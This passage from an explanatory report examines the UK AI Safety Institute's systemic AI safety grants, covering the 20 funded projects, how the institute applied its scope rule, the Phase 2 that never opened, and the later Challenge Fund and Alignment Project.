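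## What did the call fund, and what came after it?

Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects, counting the organisation named first in the AISI award announcement as the lead. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute, the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's workplace safety regulator) and Newton's Tree, a health technology company. Ministers had first named the Turing Institute as a delivery partner, but it later appeared only as a grantee.

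### The 20 projects

The projects differ widely in method. At Nottingham, Carl Macrae set out to develop ways to investigate and learn from systemic AI incidents, roughly as aviation authorities do after an accident. The Turing Institute's team proposed to study how AI-enabled disinformation could lead to public disorder during a security incident. Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London is about what people in workplaces need to counter systemic risks, and is most likely the one the institute meant when it mentioned AI risk training for union workers. Newton's Tree would work on overseeing language models in clinical use. At Imperial College London, Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi planned an engineering framework for running AI models confidentially.

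This variety matches what the institute had asked for. In its launch post, AISI said that useful interventions might include technical solutions, guidelines, information sharing and new forms of governance. In its list of example projects, it also told applicants that the field drew on safety science, the part of engineering concerned with making systems and infrastructure safer. Macrae's project and the Health and Safety Executive's project on AI in high-hazard environments both belong to that tradition.

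Coverage of the suggested topics was uneven. Six of the 20 titles mention AI agents, and three of those projects (at Edinburgh, Leeds and King's College London) are about how agents cooperate or compete with each other. The institute wanted to know whether agents might collude without their designers intending it. No title mentions food, water, energy or insurance, which were all on the institute's list, or education, which the institute said the portfolio covered. Titles are only a rough guide, and the project on high-hazard environments may well deal with energy, but the institute probably learned more about agents than about several of the sectors it had named.

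Most of the teams were also fairly conventional. The AI Safety Institute had told applicants that it welcomed collaboration, "especially between academic, industry and civil society researchers". Only seven of the 20 awards are listed with more than one organisation, and five of those seven are partnerships between universities or academic research institutes. The clearest exception is a King's College London project with two companies, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics, on training people to work safely with AI-controlled machinery. No trade union or patient group appears in the list, though some may have joined as project partners or subcontractors, whom the institute did not necessarily name.

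### How strictly did the institute apply its scope rule?

Most of the awards clearly concern the systems around AI rather than the models themselves, as the call required. Oxford's *AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model*, led by roboticist Nick Hawes and philosopher Ruth Chang, is the hardest to reconcile with that rule.

Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Suppose someone cannot decide between two careers. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. An AI system that chooses by giving each option a single score cannot represent parity, because one score can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. It will pick the option with the higher score, however small the margin. A system that could recognise parity might instead pass the decision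 to a person.

The institute described this line of work as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory" that would lead to "safer and more aligned choices". By the institute's own definition, this is model safety, because the work changes how the AI chooses rather than the institution that relies on it. The institute had asked about reliance on AI in courts and hospitals, and one could argue that the work fits because they need to know which decisions to leave to people. But that argument would also cover training a chatbot to be more factual, which the institute had explicitly ruled out.

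A few other projects are near the limit of the call's scope. Another Oxford team planned to evaluate and certify agents that work with a computer's operating system. Testing an agent is ordinary model safety, but a certificate that buyers could rely on would be a systemic measure. A Southampton project deals with AI models that can work out where someone took a photograph. It would be in scope if its remedy changed how people share photographs, but not if it taught a model to refuse such requests. Imperial's project is highly technical but fits more clearly, because it secures the infrastructure on which a model runs.

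The institute seems to have treated the rule as a strong preference. It also described the programme more loosely later. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute listed several objectives for the programme on its grants page, including methods to ensure that AI systems "operate safely and predictably at scale", a phrase that could equally describe model safety.

### What happened to Phase 2?

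Computer Weekly reported that when ministers announced the programme in May 2024, they said the most promising proposals would become longer-term projects and might receive further funding. By October, this had become a plan for a second phase of larger grants. The AI Safety Institute said it expected to use the results of Phase 1 to decide what to fund in Phase 2, and one of its main criteria for Phase 1's success was finding promising directions for those larger grants. It told applicants only that more information on how to get Phase 2 funding would come "at a later date".

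The institute does not appear to have opened Phase 2, or to have explained what happened to the £4.5 million left in the programme's budget. Its award announcement refers to the insights expected from the projects over the next 12 months, but not to another round. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a document for applicants to a later fund, still refers to "the Systemic Safety Phase 1 programme". That may mean a second phase was still possible in August 2025, or only that staff had kept using the old name.

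A change of priorities seems the most likely reason for the missing £4.5 million. The institute took on its new name and its emphasis on security within days of the projects' planned start, and it opened two other funds in the next six months. A general shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason. DSIT says in its annual report for 2025–26 that its research budget for the four years from 2026–27 includes £240 million for the institute, and the missing money is less than 2% of that.

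### The Challenge Fund

The first of these, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025 with a budget of £5 million. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profit organisations worldwide. It covered topics including the misuse of AI, human oversight of autonomous systems, and possible disruption from AI failures in financial markets, healthcare or energy grids, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

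The Challenge Fund was probably not Phase 2 under another title, although the last of those subjects is essentially systemic AI safety and the fund's £5 million is close to the £4.5 million that remained from the earlier programme. Neither the government nor the institute described it as Phase 2. It also does not fit the plan for Phase 2, because the maximum grant was no larger than before and the fund opened only a month after the first projects were due to start, much too early to draw on their results.

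Applicants began with a short expression of interest. If the AI Security Institute shortlisted them, one of its researchers, called a research sponsor, helped them develop a full proposal. The institute allowed up to 12 weeks for shortlisting, typically four to six weeks for work on the proposal, and up to 12 more weeks for a decision. An applicant could therefore wait about 30 weeks, although the UK government had said it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. This was potentially much slower than the systemic call, which had planned to take no more than 66 days from its deadline.

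The original payment terms were also hard on small organisations. The institute planned to pay at the end of a project, after approving the final report, and would consider earlier part payments only case by case. A charity with a £200,000 project might have had to cover the whole sum itself and wait to be reimbursed.

After three months and more than a hundred applications, the institute switched to monthly payments in arrears. The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* describes this as a response to feedback from potential applicants. The institute also published guidance on eligible costs at the same time, because budgeting had been "a common source of confusion".

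### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025, was much larger and had a different subject, alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to follow human intentions and remain under human control. The institute leads the fund, but the money comes from a coalition of governments, companies and charitable funders. The fund began with £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

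The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, and the fund backed 60. Grants averaged about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to those projects. The overall success rate, at most 7.5%, was close to that of the systemic call. But about 59% of shortlisted applicants won a grant, compared with 24% in the systemic call, so teams that wrote a full proposal had much better odds.

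Many of the projects are about how models work. At Stanford, for example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. But the economists Dirk Bergemann, of Yale, and Stephen Morris, of MIT, are working partly on institutions and rules for deployed AI systems, including what changes when designers can make an AI forget things. That part of their project could probably have fit the systemic call if they had had a British lead.

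The Alignment Project's second round did not open on schedule. On 20 February 2026, ministers said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that it would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave the same date in March. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute expected to run further academic grant programmes but did not specify their topics. Applicants who had planned around a later round were left waiting, as with Phase 2 of the systemic grants.

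| | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Size | £5 million in total; £50,000 to £200,000 per project | £15 million at launch, later £27 million; £50,000 to £1 million per project, with more possible |
| Who may apply | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
| Selection | Expression of interest, then a full proposal developed with an institute researcher | The same two stages, with a final panel independent of those researchers |
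| Payment | At first on completion; monthly in arrears after three months | Monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones |

### Which changes fixed a problem?

Some of the new terms dealt with difficulties that the systemic call had also created, most clearly in recruitment. The AI Security Institute wanted Alignment Project teams to start within about two weeks of signing their funding agreement. One applicant objected that this left no time to recruit researchers, and that any delay in hiring would use up part of the project's fixed term. The institute replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable, and that it would not reject an otherwise strong proposal for that reason alone. It would also consider a start as late as March 2026, about four months after the planned decisions, if a team really needed it.

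Systemic grantees had a single planned start date and almost no chance of an extension, so the later terms were an improvement. They were also partly a concession, since the institute still preferred a quick start. Applicants who read only the main guidance might not have known how flexible the institute was.

The Alignment Project also put less strain on university budgets. It paid 100% of eligible costs, whereas UKRI usually pays universities 80% of the full cost. The difference is smaller than it looks because the fund accepted only overheads that directly supported the project, so a university might still have had to pay for some services included in a full costing.

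The institute's answers were more welcoming to researchers without an employer, but not entirely consistent. It said that independent researchers could apply and that it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. Elsewhere in the same document, it required lead applicants to have an employment contract with their host for the length of the funding. An independent researcher would have needed to ask which rule applied.

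In the systemic call, an applicant whose proposal confused a reviewer had no chance to explain it. In both later funds, shortlisted applicants could work through weak points before the final assessment with a research sponsor who knew the field. The sponsor did not sit on the final panel, which reduced the risk that sponsors would favour proposals they had helped to write. Applicants to the later funds also wrote less at the start. The first form for the Alignment Project allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would deliver and 200 on its budget, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

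Other differences come from the subject of the research. Experiments on large models need more money and computing than a study of how a council uses AI, which helps to explain the million-pound grants and the cloud computing from Amazon. The UK government also invited investors to back alignment start-ups, which could receive venture capital in return for a share of the business. Venture capital suits a firm with a product to sell, but it would do little for most research on public institutions.

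The institute's own researchers knew alignment well, so it could also rely on them to review first-stage applications in that field. The systemic call had needed outside reviewers because its applications could cover anything from telecoms to the courts. The later funds were open to applicants worldwide, which removed the barrier created by the UK-lead rule. That change partly reflected the new subject, since work on training methods, unlike a study of British hospitals, can be done anywhere.

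The AI Security Institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants from the systemic call to pursue their research through the Alignment Project. That was useful advice for a team working on AI agents, but it would have been harder to follow for a team wanting to study how much doctors rely on chatbots. The institute accepted non-technical proposals and work on sectors such as health only if they fitted the Alignment Project's priorities, so the study of doctors would have had to become a project about alignment.
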